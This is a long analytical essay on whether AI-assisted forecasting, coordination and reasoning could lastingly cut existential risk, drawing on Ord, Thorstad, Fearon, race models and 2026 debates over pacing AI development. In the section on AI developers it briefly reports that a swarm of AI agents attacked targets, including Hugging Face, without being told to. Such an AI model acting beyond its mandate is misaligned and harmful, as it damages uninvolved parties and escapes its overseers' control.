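# Could AI-improved collective reasoning and foresight lastingly reduce existential risk?

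## What better judgment would have to achieve to end the period of high risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian regime that lasts long enough to entrench itself with each new surveillance technology. Societies normally learn to handle disasters by living through one and rebuilding better. They can't do that after an existential catastrophe, so people have to foresee and prevent it.

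Ord thinks existential risk is much higher now than it used to be. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and they almost certainly would not have if asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century. Since 1945 people have added new dangers, starting with nuclear weapons. Ord puts the total risk at about 1% for the last century and about one in six for this one. These figures are one person's judgments, and he says nobody can give the probabilities with precision. But anyone who accepts something like them has to accept that the situation is temporary, because humanity could not expect to survive many centuries at one in six.

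The astronomer Carl Sagan used the name "time of perils" for this limited period of high existential risk, which would be followed by very low risk if humanity survives it. He blamed the danger on humans having "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord agrees, writing that power has grown exponentially while wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He compares humanity to an adolescent who risks the rest of his life for the next few hours. (If humanity's lifespan were scaled to a single human life, a four-year election cycle would last about four hours.) In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) describes the hopeful version of the story, in which wisdom catches up with technology within a few centuries and people then act to reduce the risks.

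If the problem is a lack of wisdom, quickly making whole societies wiser would be very valuable. Some researchers now think AI could do this.

### The Forethought proposal

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, but that some applications of AI could help people through the danger. It sorts the promising applications into three clusters.

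Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true, foresee consequences or reason better. Forethought's examples are forecasting systems that could warn of new technologies and their strategic effects, systems that check facts or rate other AI systems for truthfulness, and AI that helps with moral and philosophical questions, where a subtle mistake could be catastrophic.

Coordination-enabling tools are meant for cases where people can see a better outcome but fail to reach it because each party's own incentives favor something else. An automated negotiator could search for agreements that human negotiators miss for lack of time, or handle information that neither side would show the other. AI inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty without leaking secrets. Monitoring systems could make sure that nobody is building extremely destructive weapons, without intruding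 on people's privacy as surveillance usually does.

Risk-targeted tools each address one danger. They include automated research into AI safety, better information security to stop powerful models from spreading, and screening to keep malicious actors from synthesising new pandemic viruses.

Forethought matches the clusters to three steps: identifying the challenges and the strategies that might meet them, coordinating on those strategies, and implementing them. It also concedes that the coordination tools could do harm. A small clique could use them to take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in humanity's choices before people are wise enough to choose well.

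Most of this is an argument for building helpful tools sooner than the market would, not for the much larger claim that the tools would end the time of perils. How much larger that claim is depends on how far the risk would have to fall, which we can work out with a simple model.

### How far the risk has to fall

The model goes back to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to challenge the common belief that the higher the risk is, the more valuable it is to reduce it.

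Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v. The chance of an existential catastrophe is r in each of the next N centuries, and after that it drops to r_l, the post-peril risk: the existential risk per century that remains once the time of perils has ended. To keep things simple, every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. A world that has reached safety is then worth the sum of all its later centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it:

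V_safe = v(1 − r_l) + v(1 − r_l)² + … = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

With a post-peril risk of 1% that comes to 99 centuries' worth of value, and with 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now let somebody take an action X that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks as they were. Thorstad derives its value as

V[X] = f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·f·V_safe

The term before the plus sign is the extra value expected during the perilous period, and it can never exceed v. Any large value has to come from the term after it, which multiplies the added chance of surviving this century (f·r) by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries and by the value of the safe world beyond them.

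Take a risk of 20% per century, a perilous period of two centuries, and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. With a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the early part is worth 0.036v and the later part 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999v, which makes about 16v altogether. With a post-peril risk of 1% the total is only 1.6v. And if the risk never falls at all, the same action is worth 0.1v, a tenth of one century, whether the constant risk is 20% or 2%. Thorstad works out the other combinations:

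| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(A sentence in his text attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1%. That is a slip; by the formula and by the table it belongs to 0.01%.)

So the perilous period has to be short and the risk after it has to be very low. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, uses an analogy to show why the length matters. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will have a long and happy life if he survives, should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts a whole year, he will almost certainly die whatever he does, and should enjoy the time he has left.

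Thorstad quotes Ord's estimate that all natural risk over the next century amounts to one in ten thousand, or 0.01%. To reach the bottom row of the table, people would therefore have to eliminate practically all the risk they create.

Making everyone somewhat wiser, permanently, does not get humanity out of danger if it lowers the risk a little in every century rather than a lot after some turning point. Thorstad covers this case too. At a starting risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever is worth five-ninths of one century. Cutting it by nine-tenths forever is worth much more, 45 centuries, but the remaining risk of 2% per century still leaves an expected future of only about 50 centuries.

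The table understates the proposal's value in one respect. Thorstad evaluates an action that improves the odds of reaching a safe period that is coming anyway, whereas better judgment is supposed to bring the safe period about. His formula for the value of the world can be applied to that case too, though he does not use it this way. If risk stays at 20% per century forever, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, the future is worth about 641v. Causing that fall in risk would therefore be worth about 637v, and even a 1% chance of causing it would be worth more than 6v. This makes the proposal look very attractive, but only if somebody can explain how better judgment would reduce risk two-hundredfold.

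### The argument from wisdom

Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would end the period of high risk. People who think the risk is high usually think so because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful. By that reasoning, the risk should keep rising. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will outpace technology's growing power. Sagan and Ord appeal to "wisdom", but they say little about what it consists of, why it should increase sharply, or how the increase would reduce risk quickly and lastingly.

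Bostrom gave a slightly more concrete account in 2014, writing that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise over this century, as prejudices recede, insights accumulate and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable, but these trends are moderate and familiar, and he sees no prospect that they would cut the risk manyfold. He also points out that Bostrom attributes the view to an optimist, and that even the optimist doesn't claim that sanity alone would be enough.

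Ord's version depends on what he calls civilizational virtues, which are traits such as prudence, patience and unity that belong to humanity as a group. A group can have properties its members lack, so humanity might become much more patient even if the average person does not. Thorstad tests the idea on two of these virtues.

He first considers the effect of uniting humanity. A united humanity would weigh a danger to everyone, whereas a single nation weighs only the danger to its own citizens and their descendants. But merging with the rest of the world would increase the population of a nation with 5% of the world's people only twentyfold, so the importance it attaches to reducing existential risk could rise at most twentyfold. Thorstad considers this substantial but still orders of magnitude short of what is needed. If a twentyfold rise in concern produced a twentyfold fall in risk, which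 Thorstad does not claim, a 20% risk would fall to 1%, the top row of the table.

This argument seems to me to cover only half of what unity would do, the effect on how much a decision-maker cares about the danger. But much of the danger comes from arms races and wars between states, and states that had really merged would have no rivals. Population ratios do not limit that gain. The twentyfold figure is also not evidence about whether better tools could bring about this kind of unity.

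Greater patience is a less promising solution. Governments can give more weight to future people, and some already try to. Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies and official commissioners who speak for future generations, and Ord mentions the commissioner in Wales. But Thorstad cannot find a mechanism by which a largely impatient population would become patient enough to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Voters might well throw out any system of government that was much more patient than they are.

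Patience may matter little while the risk is one in six per century, because people now alive have strong selfish reasons to want it lower. Thorstad himself allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the benefits to the living alone. But the selfish reason weakens as the measures succeed. Once the risk is down to 1%, a further fall to 0.01% does very little for anyone alive, and in the model nearly all of the value lies in that further fall. Self-interest might bring about the first reductions, but the rest would take patience, or institutions that keep lowering the risk without depending on voters' feelings.

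Anders Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025) has since partly answered the charge of vagueness. He concludes that a civilization can in principle have virtues, which he defines as acquired traits that produce good outcomes or are good in themselves. His best example is science. Individual researchers are biased and fallible, but the scientific community's routines weed out mistakes, so the community can be a better judge than its members. People invented those routines, which suggests that they could invent others, as the makers of epistemic tools hope to do.

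Sandberg is more doubtful that humanity would act on what it knows. He writes that humanity's institutions allow it to reflect, but that in a world of semi-anarchic states they have too little control over what it does. There have been successes, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. There is now a decent account of what collective wisdom might be, but still no estimate of how much risk it would remove, and Thorstad's objection was mostly about that amount.

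### AI, and the appeal to small probabilities

Thorstad's objection does not directly apply to the AI proposal, because he explicitly sets AI aside. In a footnote, he declines to address the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. He says the argument raises too many questions for one paper. The abstract of his August 2022 forum version likewise limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI.

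Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examines the AI version, in which people build very powerful AI that shares their aims, and this AI then solves the other existential risks and keeps them solved. It breaks the case for giving this overwhelming priority into 18 premises, including that such AI would be capable enough to deal with every other threat and that the long future it secured would be good. It calls all of them controversial to some degree. Some premises may be unnecessary, and Rethink Priorities assigns no probabilities, but it thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. It also quotes a far more confident researcher, Carl Shulman, who thinks it more than 50% likely that civilization reaches a robustly safe state.

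The Forethought proposal requires less of AI, because people still make the decisions and AI only helps them decide well. It therefore does not need some of the 18 premises. But it is also less powerful than the strong version, because an AI that governs the world can keep a risk down by itself, while a forecast or a draft treaty has no effect until people act on it.

Perhaps none of this needs to be likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has argued against Thorstad that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. If he is right, critics would have to show that the time of perils hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just that the case for it is "inconclusive", as *High risk, low reward* does.

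Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that the 1% needs an argument, since anybody can name a scenario with enormous stakes. He offers a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols without end, and gives it a probability below 10^(−100). Conceivable futures are countless and mutually exclusive, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and a strong claim about the future should get a tiny probability until somebody argues for a higher one. The time of perils, in the form that yields huge values, combines several strong claims: that the risk is now 10–20% per century, that it will drop within a few centuries by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay down without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad adds that the appeal to small probabilities can be made only a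 limited number of times. Defenders of the far future's importance also make it about the right theories of decision and morality, and each use lowers the expected value they can claim by orders of magnitude.

In a comment on the essay, Yetter-Chappell replies that he was making a point about how expected value works, not trying to prove any particular probability. He also finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. He is surely right, because people want to survive and will work for it, while nobody is working to bring about the time of carols.

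Thorstad's own formula helps show where he and Yetter-Chappell disagree. Suppose we give a 1% credence to a two-century perilous period followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 99% credence to a risk that never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7v, which is seventeen times what it would be worth if we were certain that risk would never fall, but far from astronomical. If the post-peril risk is instead one in a million, the same 1% credence yields about 160v. (Neither philosopher does this calculation.) So a small credence can be enough to make the case, but only if it is a credence in an extremely low risk that lasts for an extremely long time, and that is the claim for which even 1% is hardest to justify. Yetter-Chappell's logic is sound, but Thorstad is right that it does not supply the credence. Justifying that credence would take a believable mechanism for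 keeping risk so low for so long.

### The four steps

For better judgment to end the period of high risk, people have to see a danger in time, agree on a response, and carry it out. These are Forethought's three steps. Ord's formula for leaving the precipice, "We get it low, and we keep it low," adds a fourth, which is to keep the risk low. Sandberg's account of how civilization became greener follows the same sequence. Scientists noticed environmental dangers, activists and intellectuals brought them into public debate, governments and international bodies responded with laws, treaties and funded projects, and the resulting institutions now guide what people do next.

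A made-up example shows roughly how well each step would have to work. Suppose better tools enabled people to recognise nine in ten of the dangers that would otherwise prove fatal, agree on a response to nine in ten of those, and carry out nine in ten of the responses. That would be far better than any government's record today. It would avert 73% of the catastrophes and reduce a risk of 20% per century to about 5%. For the risk to fall to 0.1%, each step could fail only about once in 600 times.

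The steps also fail for different reasons. A forecast can inform a government or company of a danger, but one that understands the danger may still gain by adding to it. Keeping the risk low means repeating the first three steps for as long as there are people, with technologies nobody has thought of yet and under leaders who have never lived through a time of high risk.

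## Ignorance and bad incentives as causes of self-inflicted catastrophe

Better knowledge obviously cures ignorance, but it is much less obvious that it cures misaligned incentives, where each actor gains from conduct that leaves all of them worse off. So the value of epistemic tools depends a lot on which of the two is causing the danger.

A hypothetical example separates ignorance from bad incentives. Two rivals each choose whether to build a dangerous technology. A side that builds takes an advantage worth 10 from its rival and adds a probability e of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. It therefore gains 10 and loses 100e in expectation, whatever its rival does.

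If e is 20%, building leaves even the builder worse off, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 20. If both sides know this, neither builds. If they build anyway, they must think e is much lower, perhaps 2%, and correcting their estimate would make both better off.

If e is 5%, one side's expected results look like this:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −15 |
| Build | +5 | −10 |

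Each side is 5 better off if it builds, whatever the other does. So both build and end up at −10, when they could have had 0. Knowing every number in the table doesn't change this. The same goes for any e between 0 and 10%.

Perfect knowledge stops the rivals from building a technology only if its risk exceeds the advantage divided by the loss, which here is 10/100, or 10%. Rivals who accept a risk of up to 10% whenever a tempting technology comes along will not get their risk anywhere near 0.1% per century. If each side cared more about the catastrophe and counted it as a loss of 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. A single government over both sides would refuse to build at any e above zero, because the 10 would only move from one side to the other.

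Accurate knowledge can even do harm here. Suppose both sides believe that e is 15% and so abstain. If a better forecast then lowers their estimate to 8%, both build, and each loses 16 in expectation.

### Why informed states still fight

Political scientists have long asked a similar question about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so both would be better off agreeing to its likely outcome without fighting. As a made-up example, suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 10. On average, a war would leave the first state with 50 and the second with 30. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives the first between 50 and 70.

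Fearon argues that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. The fact that a state expected to gain from a war therefore does not explain it, and neither does the lack of a world government to stop it. In a security dilemma, one state's measures for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind, but this does not by itself explain why the states failed to strike a bargain. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders, and also leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, though he thinks the second case is very important in practice. For rational states that each act as a single agent, he finds three logically coherent explanations of war.

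One is private information that a state has reasons to misrepresent. Suppose the first state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. It can now expect 70 from a war, so it will reject an offer of 60 that the other side considers generous. It could say how strong it is, but a weak state would claim the same strength to get better terms, so its rival has no reason to believe it. Showing the weapon would be more convincing, but might let the rival prepare against it.

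Another cause is the commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial agreement fails because one party will later have reason to break it. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war. A declining state fears what a rising rival will demand in twenty years. The rising state would gladly promise restraint to avoid a war while it is weak, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong.

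The last explanation is that the stakes may be indivisible, such as which prince gets the throne of Spain. Fearon finds this less compelling, because states can usually compensate each other, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Where they can't, he thinks the obstacle is usually domestic politics or some other mechanism, not the disputed issue itself.

Better information could prevent some wars of the first kind. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records might align the expectations of opposing parties. If both states trusted a system that put the stronger one's chance of winning at 80%, the weaker one would know to offer more. But a state with a secret has strong reason to keep it from the forecaster too, and a leader's willingness to suffer losses may not be recorded anywhere. More knowledge of the present situation does not solve commitment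 problems. A remedy has to change what a party can do or gain later, for instance through verification (checking that parties keep their agreements). Tools that search for side payments might occasionally help settle a dispute over an indivisible stake, if leaders could win support for the deal at home.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problems behind Fearon's first two explanations, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This seems plausible, since it is hard to see how a state about to gain overwhelming power could guarantee its future good behaviour. An accurate forecast of when it will gain that power would not reassure its rivals, and might give them a deadline for attacking.

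### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

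Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − h, where h is the enmity between teams. At h = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at h = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, for three states of knowledge:

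- If no team knows any capability, including its own, all n teams choose s = µ/(hn), or full safety where that comes to 1 or more.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(hn − h + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the big risks, because caution would leave them with little chance of winning.
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins with s = Δ/h, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. It keeps just few enough precautions that the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it.

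Putting some numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity h | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout the model. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, as in the bottom two rows, public knowledge (everyone knows everything) is safer than private knowledge (each team knows only about itself). Disaster is likely under private knowledge only if all the teams are weak, but under public knowledge it is likely whenever the top two are close in skill.

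I don't think this result shows that knowledge in general is dangerous. The model varies only what teams know about capabilities. Every team already knows exactly how much danger it adds by dropping a precaution, so the model doesn't cover a tool that reveals a danger nobody had noticed. The teams also can't make agreements, and Armstrong and his colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. But the result is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of forecast. "This design is likely to kill everyone" and "your rival is three months behind you" are both useful information, but the second could easily make a race worse.

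The safest case in the model, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, may no longer be available. In 2013 Armstrong and his colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in this position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. In 2026 anyone can look up how the leading companies' models compare on public tests. The model's other ways to reduce risk are still available, above all lowering enmity between teams, which Armstrong and his colleagues suggest doing through shared technology, joint projects and common aims.

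### Ozone, Cuba and pandemics

The ozone layer is the best example of knowledge helping to prevent a catastrophe. For decades hardly anyone suspected that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were harmful. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that these gases could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The American government had estimated that cuts would save its own citizens far more than they cost, mostly by preventing skin cancers. In terms of the example, e was above the line for the largest producer. Some countries still needed incentives to join, so the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

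Climate change, where the incentives are worse, has had an enormous amount of research and much less success. The blogger elias-jw, in *When deliberation meets reality*, cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that groups fail to act in their common interest because each member would rather let the others contribute, but puts more weight on speed. Opponents of action can raise a doubt about climate science with a press release, while answering it properly takes years, so they can always ask for more research. On this view, AI that answered questions quickly would take away their main tactic. I doubt that would be enough, because people whose income depends on delay will presumably find new ways to cause it. By elias-jw's own account, the same opponents also split the coalition over remedies, setting supporters of a carbon tax against supporters of tradable permits.

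Ignorance was dangerous in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officials considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons, and American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Better information on either point would have made the Americans more careful.

But the Soviet government had hidden the missiles and denied that they were there, which fits Fearon's description of private information with a reason to misrepresent it. The rivalry itself was not a misunderstanding either. A year earlier the American government had truthfully announced that it was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and the announcement may well have been one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. So accurate information may have helped to cause the crisis, even though more of it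 could have made the final days much safer.

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics before 2020. They had dealt with SARS in 2003 and an influenza pandemic in 2009. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill tens of millions of people and that the world was not ready. Yet the United States had still not fully replaced the masks it took from its national stockpile in 2009.

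Some of this was ignorance, since nobody knew which virus would come or when, and several countries had planned mainly for influenza. But governments did not need a better forecast to know that they should buy masks. A minister who buys them bears the cost today and gets no thanks if the pandemic comes under a successor or not at all. A country that promptly reports an outbreak may also face travel bans. Early detection tools could reveal outbreaks sooner, but they would not by themselves make reporting them attractive.

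Three cases are too few to show how much of total existential risk comes from ignorance and how much from bad incentives, but they suggest that the two often interact. In the Cuban case, one side was ignorant because the other had an incentive to keep it uninformed. In the pandemic case, governments had little reason to act on what they knew.

### AI developers in 2026

The people building advanced AI are now among the loudest in warning about it, so they are a useful test of what knowledge alone can do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that AI's capabilities may soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing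 frontier AI development. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out that they do not ask for a pause.

Some signatories describe the problem almost exactly as the two-rival example does. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that companies and countries have an interest in accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity would be better off if AI arrived more slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists some obstacles to slowing down. Roughly 40% of the stock market depends on hopes for AI, and American companies and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

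Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets, including the company Hugging Face, that nobody had told them to attack. His plan has three steps:

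1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step makes a company's conduct easier to check, and a company can take it without falling far behind its competitors. The steps that would limit the speed of the race depend on other people.

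Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under a February 2026 revision, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this from a well-informed company in the 5% version of the example.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Competition has hindered even the first step. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, in order to protect the companies' intellectual property.

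There is reason to doubt some of this, because a company that wants to keep building AI has an obvious motive for saying it would slow down if the others did. Developers also disagree about how large the danger is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If that is true, knowledge of the risk still matters a great deal. If the risk is so high that even the winner of the race can expect to be worse off, convincing evidence of this would give every developer a selfish reason to stop, but it would have to convince even the least worried of them.

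### How beliefs can change the incentives

Optimists can reply that the example treats incentives as fixed, when they depend partly on what people believe. In the version where e is 5%, a fine of 6 for building would turn the builder's gain of 5 into a loss of 1, so both sides would abstain. Voters who understood the odds would have good reason to demand such a fine, since without it everyone ends up at −10.

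There are some signs of such a process. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter on its website that called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, but insisted that this would not replace government action. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. Governments may also have to remove legal obstacles they have created. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to a pause even if they all wanted one.

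Beliefs about rivals can matter as much as beliefs about the danger. In the original example, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so beliefs about the rival don't matter. But suppose that getting ahead alone is worth only 2, because customers and allies dislike a reckless leader, while falling behind still means losing 10. If both build, neither is ahead. With e still at 5%, a side that expects its rival to abstain does best to abstain too, since building would gain it 2 but lose it 5. A side that expects its rival to build will build. Each side should abstain if it thinks the chance of the other building is below 37.5%. The same two rivals, facing the same danger, can therefore end up at 0 or at −10 depending on what they expect of each other.

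In a situation like this, it helps if people know about the danger and know that everyone else knows too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Public positions have since moved closer. After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That should make each company a little less afraid of slowing down alone. But a company can say such things without meaning them, and Fearon's point about misrepresentation applies to claims of goodwill as much as to claims of strength.

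Amodei also thinks that firms can change each other's incentives by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Another limitation is that this method spreads practices that help with hiring, and slowing down may not be one of them.

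I think the optimists are right about companies within one country, where voters can change the law and the law can bind every competitor. Their argument is much weaker for the United States and China, because no legislature can fine both. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". If both governments believe winning matters that much, a better estimate of the danger will change their conduct only if it shows that the winner would probably lose too, or if each comes to believe that the other would hold back.

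## AI forecasting: how it works, how accurate it is and who acts on it

People can't respond to a danger they haven't seen coming, so forecasting is a natural starting point for the proposal. It is also the epistemic tool whose accuracy is easiest to test. In 2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly more accurate than AI. By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly as accurate as they were, at least on questions about the next few months. But to reduce existential risk, forecasters would have to foresee events that are rare, often distant and mostly without precedent, and somebody would have to act on their warnings.

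### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes trying one made by the company FutureSearch to find out how likely a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections like the common cold was to succeed.

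He first had to make the question precise, because people can score a forecast only if they can later agree on whether the event happened. So he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The program then set up three subagents, further instances of the model that each investigated part of the question. Within two minutes they had read 16 websites, and the final answer cited 212 sources.

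A good forecaster also looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. For colds, the program relied heavily on 50 years of failed attempts to make a vaccine. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, includes this step in the standard prompt for its own bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the prompt requires the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

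Most systems then make several estimates and combine them. Metaculus' own bots run the same prompt five times. If the five runs gave 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median would be 7%, and the stray 30% would do no harm. (The average would be 11%.)

The last step is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a system's past 90% forecasts came true only 80% of the time, its makers can have the program change every 90% to 80%. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners of its bot tournaments make corrections like this. It also estimates that good scaffolding (the program around the model) improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

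The program estimated the chance of halving colds at 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and the answer won't be known until 2040.

Developers can test a forecasting system on past events instead of waiting for future ones. The Hindustan Times explains that they give the bot a snapshot of old data, see what it would have predicted, change its instructions and try again as often as they like. Human forecasters can't repeat a test this way because they can't forget the outcome. The method works only if the model did not learn the outcome in training.

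### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

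p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score has two parts. The first comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for getting the chance wrong, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest estimate. A Brier score means little without a comparison on the same questions, because anyone can get a nearly perfect score on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

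The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave this name to the best performers in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Some ForecastBench questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices or conflict statistics. Others are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. Epoch AI points out that the outcomes aren't known when the models answer, so the models can't have memorised them.

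In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for evidence, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning.

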